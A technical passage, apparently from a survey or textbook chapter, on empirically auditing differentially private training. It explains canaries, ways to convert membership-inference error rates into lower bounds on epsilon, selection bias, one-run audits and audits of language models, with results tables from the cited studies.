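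Their own canary, ClipBKD, is the low-variation pattern from the earlier comparison of input canaries, and it works even with short gradients. In a simple classifier, a record's gradient points along the record, so ordinary records interfere little in the direction where they vary least. The auditor finds this direction with a singular value decomposition, creates a record along it that is about as long as the real records, and gives it the label with the lowest predicted probability. The attack then compares the trained model's output on this record with its output on a blank input.

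The team tested small models on three datasets: T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and the Purchase shopping data. They fixed each threshold using 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, then trained another 1,000 models for the bound. They used 99% confidence, which lowers the ceiling to 4.54. These are their results for a two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST with a clipping limit of 1:

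| Proven ε | Lower bound, fixed starting weights | Lower bound, usual random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| none (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

Training without noise gives no privacy guarantee. In that setting, the attack succeeded every time against models with fixed starting weights, so the lower bound of 4.54 reflects the number of runs rather than the amount of leakage.

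Random starting weights made the canary hard to detect, even without noise. This protection doesn't lower the ε in the proof, because the proof must also hold against an attacker who knows the starting weights. With random starting weights and no noise, raising the clipping limit from 0.5 to 2 increased the lower bound from 0.10 to 0.79.

On the Purchase dataset, with a proven ε of 4, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46, while an ordinary membership inference attack gave 0.04. Most ClipBKD bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the proven value. Earlier improvements to the theory had lowered the proven ε more than a thousandfold from the simplest analysis, and Jagielski and colleagues concluded that gains of that size were no longer possible.

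They planted one, two, four or eight copies of the canary. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record implies kε for k records, so they divided each result by k. Extra copies are easier to detect but lower the ceiling on the bound, which is only 0.57 for eight copies. They then reported the best of the four results. If they used the same models to choose that result and to compute its bound, the union bound guarantees only 96% confidence, not the stated 99%.

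### Estimating μ before ε

The direct formula for ε makes poor use of the data when the noise is Gaussian. At μ = 1, for example, ε is about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, but an attack with equal error rates of 31% gives a lower bound of only log(0.69/0.31), or 0.8, even with unlimited runs. The formula reaches 4.4 only at a threshold where a false positive occurs about once in two million runs.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, avoid this by estimating μ first:

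μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄).

They then convert μ into ε by solving

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

In the example with μ = 1, an auditor with 500 runs on each side would expect about 154 errors of each kind. The upper limit on both error rates is then 35%, which gives a μ of at least 0.77 and an ε of at least 3.2. The direct formula gives an ε of at least 0.6 from the same counts. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods on a Gaussian mechanism, estimating μ gave a tight bound with 1,000 observations, while the direct formula needed 100 million.

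They also reduced the number of training runs by treating each update as a separate observation. At every step, the auditor draws two batches, adds a canary gradient to one, adds noise to both, and scores each noisy sum against the canary's gradient. A run of 2,500 steps gives 2,500 scores with the canary and 2,500 without it, and takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

This measures the leakage of a single step, and the auditor then calculates how the leakage adds up over a whole run. If every record took part in every step, μ would grow with the square root of the number of steps. For random batches, Nasr and colleagues used a numerical method that tracks the distribution of the privacy loss. The bound for the whole run is therefore partly measured and partly calculated, and Nasr and colleagues note that this kind of audit would probably miss a fault in how the code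 selects batches.

The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 model, with an attacker who sees every update and inserts gradients. The last column uses Bayesian intervals instead of Clopper–Pearson limits.

| Proven ε | Direct formula | Trade-off curve | Trade-off curve, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

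Results were similar on Purchase and on images made of random pixels. In the 2021 study of six attackers, the lower bound came close to the proven ε only when the attacker chose the whole dataset. The new results suggest that the proven ε is also nearly tight for ordinary data, as long as the attacker sees every update.

Greater precision also helps find faults in code. Nasr and colleagues tested code that claimed an ε of 1.27 for one step but added too little noise. Their method detected the violation when the actual ε was 1.57, while the older methods still missed it at 2.17.

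The bounds were much lower with access to only the final model. At a proven ε of 8, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports a lower bound of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 using 2,000 models, and no bound above zero on the random images.

### When the Gaussian assumption fails

An auditor who converts μ into ε assumes that the best attack's errors follow the Gaussian trade-off curve. One measured pair of error rates then determines the whole curve, including the part for rare outcomes, which determines ε at a small δ. No one has observed those outcomes, so if the true curve has another shape, the resulting ε can be too high or too low.

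The ε obtained by converting from μ can be far too high. Suppose an algorithm reports whether a record was in its data, and the report is correct 73% of the time. The ratio of correct to incorrect reports is 0.73/0.27, and its natural logarithm gives ε = 1, ignoring rounding. But those error rates correspond to μ = 1.23, which converts to an ε of 5.6. An auditor who relied on the conversion would wrongly accuse a developer who claimed ε = 1 of a serious violation.

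The assumption can also fail for DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues prove that the curve need not be Gaussian when training samples batches at random, or when the attacker sees only the final model. Their counterexample for sampling has a single record with the value 0 or 1. The algorithm includes the record with probability one half, then adds Gaussian noise. An auditor who chooses a threshold with a 31% false positive rate gets μ = 0.5, or an ε of 2.0. At a false positive rate of 0.13%, the same attack gives μ = 0.74, or an ε of 3.1. Both estimates are too low, because the actual ε for detecting a 1 is about 3.5.

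The assumption also greatly raises the highest lower bound that a given number of models can produce. Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 CIFAR-10 models with clipping but no noise, half of them with a canary, and reported lower bounds of 23 to 41. The highest possible result with that many models was 44, whereas the direct formula with Clopper–Pearson limits could not have certified more than 5.6. The attack was almost perfect, which is good evidence that clipping alone gives little protection, but the figure of 41 depends on an assumed curve.

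An auditor can test a claim about μ without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. If a developer claims μ = 1 and the attack's errors fall below the curve for μ = 1, the claim is false. The auditor needs an assumption about the shape only to turn the result into a bound on ε. For a single step that includes every record, the noise is Gaussian by design, so the conversion is exact. Nasr and colleagues used a numerically computed curve for DP-SGD with random batches in their audits of whole runs. When the attacker has less access, the auditor should also report the direct bound, as Modi and colleagues do.

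### Bayesian and density-based estimates

Clopper–Pearson limits allow for the worst plausible value of both error rates at once, which rarely occurs. In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) instead calculate how probable each pair of error rates is. They start from a standard neutral prior for each rate, Beta(½, ½), which becomes Beta(½ + k, ½ + n − k) after k errors in n trials. The probability that ε is below a given value is then the total probability of all pairs that this value allows.

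In their example, an attack makes 35 false negatives in 100 trials and 25 false positives in another 100. Calculating separate intervals for the two error rates gives an ε between 0.30 and 1.49 at a nominal 90% level. Treating the rates jointly gives 0.52 to 1.27, an interval nearly 40% narrower. For an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating ε to within ±0.15 took about 1,500 samples with Clopper–Pearson intervals and just over 500 with the Bayesian method.

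A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing ε, given the prior and the data, whereas a 95% confidence procedure gives a valid bound in at least 95% of repeated audits, whatever the true ε. The prior matters most when there are few or no errors, which is also when the bound is highest. Nasr and colleagues therefore caution that comparing the two kinds of interval may be slightly unfair. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from complicated probability distributions.

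Density-based estimates use the scores themselves instead of counting errors at one threshold. The auditor estimates the distribution of scores with the canary, p₁, and without it, p₀, then finds the ε at which

∫ max{p₁(s) − e^ε · p₀(s), 0} ds = δ,

and repeats the calculation with p₁ and p₀ exchanged. This uses all the data and needs no threshold. But at small δ the answer depends on the far tails, where there are few scores or none, so the result largely reflects the method used to smooth or fit the distributions. Unless the auditor also bounds the error in those tails, it is only an estimate and cannot prove a violation.

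### Choosing the best result after seeing the data

The most common statistical error in these audits is to skip the separate models in step 2. The auditor tries every threshold on the same scores, computes a bound for each, and reports the highest. Each bound on its own has at most a 5% chance of being too high, but picking the highest makes an overestimate more likely.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* measures the effect in simulated audits where the true μ is known. The researchers drew scores from two bell curves, used the best possible attack, and ran 10,000 audits in each setting at 95% confidence. For μ = 2, choosing the best threshold on the same data gave a bound above the true value in 8.9% of audits with 1,000 runs on each side and 19.4% with 10,000. With an attack this strong, a correct implementation could fail almost one audit in five instead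 of one in twenty.

More runs made the typical overestimate smaller but false alarms more frequent. False alarms probably increased because a larger sample offers more distinct thresholds to choose from, while each interval is narrower and less likely to cover the error from choosing a threshold that did well by chance.

Nasr and colleagues chose their thresholds in this way and acknowledged that the resulting bounds are "technically not valid". They noted that under Gaussian differential privacy every threshold gives the same μ if there are enough observations. That is true of the exact error rates, but in a finite sample the estimate at each threshold has its own random error, and the auditor picks the threshold with the most favourable estimate.

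The table shows several ways to correct this, applied to the earlier example, in which the attack detects half the canaries without false alarms and the uncorrected bound is 4.1. The calculations assume that the auditor has only those 1,000 models and that the attack does equally well on every subset of them.

| Correction | What the auditor does | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | chooses the threshold on half the models and computes the bound on the other half | 3.4 |
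| Bonferroni | lists 20 thresholds in advance and computes each limit at 99.875% confidence instead of 97.5% | 3.5 |
| DKW inequality | adds 6.1 percentage points to both error rates, which covers every threshold at once | 2.0 |
| Five-fold | chooses a threshold on each fifth of the models in turn, computes a 99% bound on the rest, and keeps the highest of the five | 3.5 |

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality does badly here because it adds the same margin to every rate, and a margin of 6.1 points is large when the measured false positive rate is zero. It does better when the auditor estimates μ from moderate error rates. No method was best in every experiment in the selection-bias study, but the study describes the five-fold method as a reasonable default.

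They also repeated earlier audits with valid methods. Jagielski and colleagues had chosen their thresholds on separate models, so their bounds did not have this bias, and the five-fold method raised them by 16% to 40%. The bounds from Nasr and colleagues' white-box audit fell. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions on CIFAR-10. Its last column shows the better of the DKW and five-fold results.

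| Proven ε | Threshold chosen on the same data | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

Part of this drop is due to the valid methods being more cautious than necessary, rather than to bias. In the simulations, they gave a bound above the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. The highest bound that the data can support therefore probably lies between the two columns. The valid bound still shows that the proof is not far from tight for this attacker at a proven ε of 8, but the audit certifies almost nothing at a proven ε of 1.

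The effect can be larger in audits that use only the final model. When Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on separate models, their bounds for DP-SGD often fell by a factor of three to ten. With a Bonferroni correction, many were close to zero.

The same error occurs when an auditor tries several canaries or attacks and reports the most successful one. The auditor can instead choose the canary in a preliminary experiment and then train new models for the bound, which is how Modi and colleagues chose their training settings. Alternatively, the auditor can count every combination tried in the Bonferroni correction. With ten canaries and 20 thresholds, or 200 combinations, the bound in the example would fall only from 3.5 to about 3.2, but the auditor would have to train 500 models for each canary.

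The auditor must also choose the correction before seeing the scores, because reporting the highest of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

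## Auditing with a single training run

Training a separate model for every observation is practical only when the models are small, and no developer will train a large language model a thousand times to audit it. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditing one canary in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 took 1,288 training runs of about eight minutes each, or about 168 hours on a data-centre GPU.

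Each of those runs yields one observation about one canary. An auditor can get more observations from a run by planting many canaries in the same model and guessing about each one. Researchers did this as early as 2021 but did not prove that the resulting bounds were valid. The usual confidence limits require independent observations, and observations of canaries that share a model are not independent.

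*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an intermediate step that Pillutla, Andrew and colleagues took the same year. Pillutla and colleagues choose the canaries in each training set at random, so one dataset belongs to many neighbouring pairs and each trained model counts towards all of them. This gives a single rigorous lower bound on ε, computed over a random combination of the pairs. The method needs far fewer models than the standard procedure, but still more than one.

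### The guessing game

Steinke and colleagues reduced the number of models to one. Their audit works as follows.

1. Choose m canaries and toss a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data, and tails leaves it out. All the ordinary records stay in.
2. Train one model.
3. Give every canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. An auditor who has only the final model uses the loss, with its sign reversed. One who sees every update adds up how far the updates moved the model along the canary's own clipped gradient.
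4. Guess "member" for the k₊ highest scores and "non-member" for the k₋ lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

Abstaining helps because scores in the middle are weak evidence of membership, and guessing on them would lower the accuracy. The coin tosses are essential because they provide the random assignment that Cebere and colleagues call the key statistical assumption of such audits. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot rely on this assumption.

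### Why one model is enough

Suppose δ = 0 and the auditor makes r guesses. Steinke and colleagues prove that, for every number v,

Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, p) ≥ v], where p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The auditor can therefore do no better than someone whose guesses are independent and each correct with probability p.

For a single canary, this follows from Bayes' rule. Before training, the odds that the canary is in the data are even. Differential privacy limits the ratio between an output's probabilities with and without the canary to e^ε, so after seeing the output the odds are at most e^ε to 1. The probability that the canary is in the data is therefore at most p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4.

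If an auditor with many canaries knew how all the other coins landed, only one canary would be in doubt. The two datasets still possible would be neighbours, so the same limit would apply. The auditor's chance of being right about the next canary is therefore at most p, whatever happened with the earlier guesses. Sharing a model can make the scores strongly correlated, but it cannot raise this chance above p. This bound on each guess is enough for the binomial limit, which does not require the guesses to be independent.

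Steinke and colleagues flip an independent coin for each canary, so they don't have to treat the canaries as one group. Grouping them would be useless, because 1,000 canaries at ε = 1 would give a limit of ε = 1,000.

Suppose an auditor guesses about all of 100 canaries and gets 90 right. The accuracy alone would suggest an ε of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. To allow for chance, the auditor looks for the largest ε at which 90 or more correct guesses would happen at most 5% of the time. This gives p = 83.6%, so

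ε ≥ log(0.836/0.164) ≈ 1.6 with 95% confidence.

If all 100 guesses are right, the auditor solves p^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 97.0% and a lower bound of about 3.5. With 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound is 5.8. A perfect attack on 1,000 separate models could give a bound of only about 4.9.

### What δ adds

When δ is above zero, the theorem adds δ·m·α to the probability on the right-hand side, to cover rare outputs that reveal a canary with certainty. The factor α depends on ε and the numbers of total and correct guesses, and never exceeds 2. With 100 canaries and δ = 0.00001, the extra term is at most 0.002, so the bounds in the example hardly change.

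The δ term matters more when there are many canaries, because the failures may all fall in the same run. With 100,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, an algorithm could reveal one canary per run on average. It could have the same average by revealing none in 95% of runs and 20 in each of the others. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for the possibility that their only run was one of those that revealed 20.

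### Results on CIFAR-10

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 gradient canaries, each in a different parameter, and an attacker who sees every update. At a proven ε of 4, one training run gave a lower bound of 1.8 on ε. At a proven ε of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy only from 78% to 76%.

Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses on the same scores and reported the best result, which is the same error as choosing a threshold after seeing the data. They acknowledged the error, called it minor, and gave a correction in the full version of their work. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* repeated the experiment 16 times to measure the effect.

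| Proven ε | Original result | Repeated, best number of guesses | Repeated, best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.57 | 3.09 |

The valid bounds are 13% to 34% lower. Modi and colleagues also searched over every combination of k₊ and k₋ and reported the highest bound, in a one-run audit with 500 mislabelled images. The corrections for choosing a threshold also work for choosing the number of guesses, except for the DKW inequality, which requires independent scores.

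Steinke and colleagues found that when the attacker could see every update, more canaries gave higher bounds, with diminishing returns, and adding ordinary records made no difference. The audit was much more sensitive to both numbers when the attacker could plant only images and see only the final model. Too few canaries gave too little evidence, but the model could not memorise them all if there were too many. Adding ordinary training images also made the bounds much lower. As in earlier studies, it was unclear whether low bounds were due to low leakage or weak attacks.

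### Why the bounds fall short

Even with access to every update, the lower bound is less than half the proven value. Some of this gap would remain even if canaries had no effect on one another. Steinke and colleagues show this with an algorithm that publishes a separate number for each of 100,000 canaries. The number is +1 if the canary is in the data and −1 if not, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. This is Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1, so ε is 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. The best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,510 guesses, 1,439 of them correct.

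Much of the loss comes from turning scores into guesses. An extreme score is much stronger evidence than one just past the threshold for guessing, but each counts as one guess. The auditor can raise the accuracy by guessing only on the most extreme scores, but this leaves fewer guesses and more sampling error. In the example, 95.3% of the guesses were correct, which corresponds to an ε of only 3.0 before allowing for chance or δ. An ε of 4.38 would permit 98.8% accuracy.

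The theorem also has to hold for every private algorithm, including one whose failures all occur in a single run. Nothing suggests that DP-SGD behaves like this, but an analysis that uses only ε and δ cannot rule it out. Steinke and colleagues therefore see little room to improve the theorem and suggest using the structure of particular algorithms instead.

### Algorithms that one run cannot audit

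*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* examines what the best possible auditor could achieve with unlimited canaries. It describes three algorithms that have infinite ε but look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit.

- Name and Shame publishes one record chosen at random. The auditor becomes certain about one canary and learns nothing about the others. A single correct guess proves nothing, because a coin toss would be right half the time.
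- All or Nothing publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. The single run will almost certainly be one in which it publishes nothing. Any audit with few runs has this weakness.
- XOR takes a list of bits and publishes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one. The one-run auditor doesn't know the others, because coin tosses decided them, and so can only guess.

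A many-run audit would expose XOR immediately, because the auditor changes one record and keeps the others fixed. The researchers prove that these three weaknesses account for the entire gap between the best one-run audit and the true ε. A one-run audit can approach the true ε only if the algorithm shows its worst-case leakage often enough, and separately for each record. The proofs assume δ = 0, but the researchers expect the findings to remain relevant when δ is small.

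The weakness that Name and Shame illustrates can affect ordinary models too. Suppose a model fully exposes 10 of 1,000 canaries and protects the rest. An auditor who guesses about only those 10 and gets them all right can certify an ε of about 1.05. A many-run audit using 1,000 models could certify an ε of 4.9 from any one of those 10.

The study describes interference between canaries as a major remaining obstacle for DP-SGD. DP-SGD publishes a noisy sum of gradients, so two canaries interfere if their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose 1,000 canaries all have the same gradient of length C, and every canary in the data takes part in one step with σ = 1. The number of canaries in the data varies with a standard deviation of about 16, so their sum varies with a standard deviation of about 16C, while the privacy noise has a standard deviation of only C. For any one canary, μ falls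 from 1 to about 0.06. If each canary's gradient is in a different parameter, μ stays at 1, which is why Steinke and colleagues never used the same parameter for two canaries.

### Testing the whole trade-off function

*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) keeps the guessing game but replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a trade-off function. This function gives tight limits for all events at once, which no single (ε, δ) pair can do.

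The proof first bounds the chance of guessing one canary correctly under a given curve. It then bounds the probability of exactly i correct guesses in terms of the probabilities of smaller counts. This second step handles the dependence between guesses, using the fact that shuffling the canaries does not change how many guesses are correct. The auditor evaluates the resulting formula numerically and rejects the curve if the observed count would be too unlikely under it.

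To report an ε, the auditor tests a family of curves, usually the Gaussian ones, and picks the most private curve that the test does not reject. As in many-run audits, this ε is reliable only if the true curve resembles those in the family. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that many researchers believe, but cannot prove, that a final model behaves like a Gaussian mechanism with extra noise.

In the repeated CIFAR-10 experiment with a proven ε of 8, using trade-off functions raised the best valid bound from 3.09 to 4.39 with the same models and canaries. Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied the older theorem at many values of δ along the Gaussian curve, which helped but left a large gap.

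Another version of the audit uses sets of k candidate records. The auditor plants one record from each set in the training data and then tries to identify it. A random guess has only a 1/k chance of being right, so each correct guess is stronger evidence of leakage and the audit needs fewer canaries.

Xiang and colleagues (2025) also use trade-off functions, but they treat the audit as a communication problem in which the coin tosses are the message, training is a noisy channel, and the auditor tries to decode the message from the model. Agrawal and colleagues report that this approach uses the ranking of the scores to select the most reliable guesses. The term "interference" comes from Xiang and colleagues.

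Steinke and colleagues showed that, at δ = 0, the output contains at most ε²/8 nats of information per canary. With 5,000 canaries and ε = 1, the model can therefore reveal at most about 900 of the 5,000 bits in the coin tosses. The limit is only useful when ε is small, because above an ε of about 2.4 it exceeds the one bit per canary that there is to reveal.

### Better scores and better canaries

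An auditor who sees only the final model can't give each canary its own parameter, so the auditor needs better ways to score or design input canaries. Scoring canaries by their loss doesn't account for how hard each one is to learn, and correcting for this with LiRA's reference models would require the extra training runs that the auditor wanted to avoid.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a correction that requires less computation. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of a quantity from other information. Here, it can predict the score that a record of a given kind would rarely exceed if the model had not trained on it. This gives each canary its own threshold without retraining the target model.

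*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) improves the canaries by adjusting their individual pixels. The method trains a model on a random half of the canaries and compares its losses on that half with its losses on the rest. It then works backwards through the training steps to find how each pixel affected the difference, changes the pixels to widen it, and repeats. Every new random half requires more training. Making a set of CIFAR-10 canaries took 96 to 120 hours, which cancels much of the time saved by auditing in one run.

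Dagréou and colleagues developed a faster method, IBIS, that also reduces interference. It first estimates how much removing each training image would change that image's own score and the scores of others. From the 10,000 images with the strongest effect on their own scores, it picks 1,000 canaries that have little effect on one another. It then adjusts their pixels to widen the gap between a model trained on all the canaries and one trained on none. It also adds a penalty when the network represents two canaries similarly.

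If canaries do not interfere, a canary's score depends only on whether that canary is in the data. IBIS can therefore compare two models instead of retraining on many random halves. It leaves one model unchanged and updates the other as the canaries' pixels change. The whole process took 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10.

The table compares four kinds of canary. The middle column is for models trained without differential privacy, and the last is for DP-SGD, using the trade-off method of Mahloujifar and colleagues. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

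| Canary | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 5% | Lower bound at a proven ε of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 5% | 0.21 |
| Mislabelled image | 22% | 0.45 |
| Metagradient | 15% | 0.86 |
| IBIS | 31% | 0.98 |

In a separate test without differential privacy, the penalty cut the measured interference about tenfold and raised the true positive rate from 11% to 31%. Part of IBIS's lead also comes from matching the canaries to the training procedure. The models trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and IBIS applied the same changes while making the canaries. Without that step, its true positive rate was 21%, about the same as for mislabelled images. For the metagradient method, Dagréou and colleagues used canaries its developers had published, because making new ones would have taken too many resources.

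Optimised canaries are not always necessary. When Dagréou and colleagues trained without cropping or flipping the images or averaging the weights over time, the attack detected every mislabelled image at a false positive rate of 5%.

Under DP-SGD, optimisation helped only when the guarantee was weak. At a proven ε of 10, both kinds of optimised canary gave clearly higher bounds than ordinary images, but they differed from each other by less than the variation between runs. At a proven ε of 4, IBIS gave an average bound of 0.21 and ordinary images gave 0.25. At a proven ε of 1, all the bounds were close to zero. Better canaries have therefore not solved the problem for an attacker who sees only the final model.

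Many-run audits remain stronger. In Dagréou and colleagues' comparison without differential privacy, a single optimised canary reached a true positive rate of 72% over the 1,288 models, against 31% for the 1,000 IBIS canaries in one model. These rates measure different things, because the first is for one canary across many models and the second is an average over many canaries. The one-run audit took about 1.3 hours, including making the canaries, while the many-run audit took about 170 hours.

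### Using the scores without guessing

Agrawal and colleagues use the information that is lost when an audit reduces canary scores to guesses. Their method requires an attacker who sees every DP-SGD update. To score a canary, they take the component of each step's noisy gradient sum in the canary's direction, add these components over all T steps, and divide by √T.

If the sampling probability is q, the canary's gradient has length C and no other record contributes in its direction, the scores have the following distributions:

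| Canary | Mean | Variance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | σ²C² | exactly Gaussian |
| Present | √T·qC | σ²C² + q(1 − q)C² | approximately Gaussian |

When the canary is in the training data, the total is only approximately Gaussian because the canary enters some batches and misses others. By the central limit theorem, the approximation improves as the number of steps grows. In the main experiment, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819, σ was 2.62 and C was 1. These values put the two means 4.1 apart, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

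The auditor estimates both means and both variances from the canary scores in a single run. They construct a 95% confidence region for these four numbers, find the pair of Gaussians in the region that implies the least leakage, and convert that pair into ε. The method avoids the selection error because the auditor doesn't have to choose a threshold.

With 5,000 canaries in a CIFAR-10 model at a proven ε of 8, the Gaussian method gave a lower bound of 6.65. The method of Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.70 and that of Steinke and colleagues 3.33, both with a correction for trying several thresholds. Across privacy settings, the Gaussian method's bound reached 63% to 84% of the proven ε. With only 100 canaries, it gave a higher bound than the other methods did with nearly 2,500. Its bound fell to 4.5 when the batch size was 1,024 instead of 4,096, because smaller batches include each canary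 less often.

An audit catches mistakes more easily when its lower bound on ε is higher. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors into code with a claimed ε of 8. An audit detects one of these errors if its lower bound exceeds 8.

| Error | Actual ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
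| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian method detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method detected two, and Steinke and colleagues' detected none.

### What the Gaussian method assumes

The improvement requires assumptions that the guessing game does not need. Each canary's gradient must have the full length C at every step, which is guaranteed for planted gradients but not for ordinary images. Other records must also contribute nothing in the canary's direction, an assumption that simulations by Agrawal and colleagues supported for gradient canaries.

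The scores must also follow a Gaussian far beyond the range that 5,000 canaries can show, because ε at δ = 0.00001 depends on events with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the error from the Gaussian approximation is only about 0.00000002 at four standard deviations from the mean. But the calculation assumes that the code samples batches and adds noise correctly, which is what an audit is supposed to test.

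The three planted errors changed the means and variances of the scores but kept their distribution Gaussian, which other errors might not do. If a bug omitted the noise in one of the 2,500 steps, the attacker could see directly which canaries were in that step's batch. But the variance of the scores would fall by only 1 part in 2,500, so the audit's result would hardly change. A guessing audit that used the same scores would also miss the bug. If an error instead gave the scores thinner tails than a Gaussian, the method could report an ε above the true value and raise a false alarm.

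The confidence region is also approximate. Agrawal and colleagues estimated its shape by repeatedly resampling the canary scores, so its actual confidence level approaches the stated 95% only as the number of scores grows. They also describe a region with an exact guarantee under the Gaussian model, but its bounds are lower, especially with few canaries.

The Gaussian shape is exact for some algorithms, such as DP-FTRL, an alternative to DP-SGD that adds noise correlated between steps. Because a planted canary enters at one known step, there is no random sampling to approximate. The auditor can undo the correlation and combine all the measurements that contain the canary into one Gaussian score.

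### Estimates for federated learning

Repeating a training run is especially impractical in federated learning, because the data is spread across many participants. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues developed an estimate for this setting that needs only one run. They observed that if canaries are random directions, an auditor can learn how an absent canary behaves by drawing new ones that took no part in training.

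One method scores each canary by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the noisy update. For an absent canary in a model with a million parameters, this score is typically within a few thousandths of zero, and its distribution has a known formula. The auditor fits a Gaussian to the scores of the canaries that took part and calculates ε by comparing it with the distribution for absent canaries. When each round produces its own update, the method uses each canary's highest score over all rounds. Agrawal and colleagues report higher estimates for DP-FTRL when they combine the evidence from every round instead.

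Steinke and colleagues point out that the estimate by Andrew and colleagues is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound on the true ε. The estimate can help a developer monitor leakage during training, but a value above the claimed ε does not prove a violation.

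## Auditing language models, synthetic data and models already trained

Most of the audits described so far tested small classifiers that trained on the same records many times. A large language model often trains on its pretraining text only once, so a single document leaves a weak trace. Pretraining is also too expensive to repeat for an audit. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, so they cannot easily find members and non-members to compare, let alone assign records to those groups at random.

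Each record in a language model's training data is a sequence of tokens. The model's loss on a record is the average of −log p over the sequence, where p is the probability the model gives to each token given the preceding tokens. A privacy claim may cover a passage, a document or everything one person wrote. Removing one document may change the model little if other documents quote it.

### Exposure of planted secrets

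Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced canaries in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), a study of unintended memorisation in language models. They planted a sentence containing a random secret, such as "the random number is" followed by nine digits. After training, they ranked all possible secrets by the model's loss, starting with the lowest. The exposure of the planted secret s is

exposure(s) = log₂ N − log₂ rank(s),

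where N is the number of possible secrets. Nine digits allow a billion secrets, so a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit. If the model never trained on the secret, every rank is equally likely and exposure averages about 1.4 bits. The other possible secrets show how the model treats similar text it has not seen, so the auditor does not need reference models.

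Exposure can be converted into a lower bound on ε because the auditor picks the secret at random. Without the canary in the training data, the chance of an exposure of k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding the canary can raise this chance to at most e^ε · 2⁻ᵏ + δ. If δ is negligible, an exposure of 10 bits therefore gives ε ≥ log(0.05 × 2¹⁰), or about 3.9, with 95% confidence.

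### Canaries with rare tokens

Developers who plant canaries in large language models have concluded that the models memorise little, but researchers have extracted training text from similar models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this discrepancy to the choice of canary. Developers usually plant random tokens, which may not be easy to memorise, whereas extraction finds whatever the model memorised best.

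Panda and colleagues' canaries each consist of an ordinary passage followed by a secret, usually a single token. They compared several ways to choose the secret:

- a random token from the vocabulary
- one of the rarest tokens in the training data
- a pair of tokens that are unlikely to occur together
- the token that the model itself considers least likely to come next.

An auditor can also add new tokens to the vocabulary, which no other record can contain. Like gradient canaries, rare and new tokens probably work because few other records affect the parameters for those tokens.

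The team fine-tuned models on data that included the canaries, then guessed "member" when the loss on a canary was low. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, their canaries raised the true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. They needed only 1,000 canaries in a dataset of 36 million tokens.

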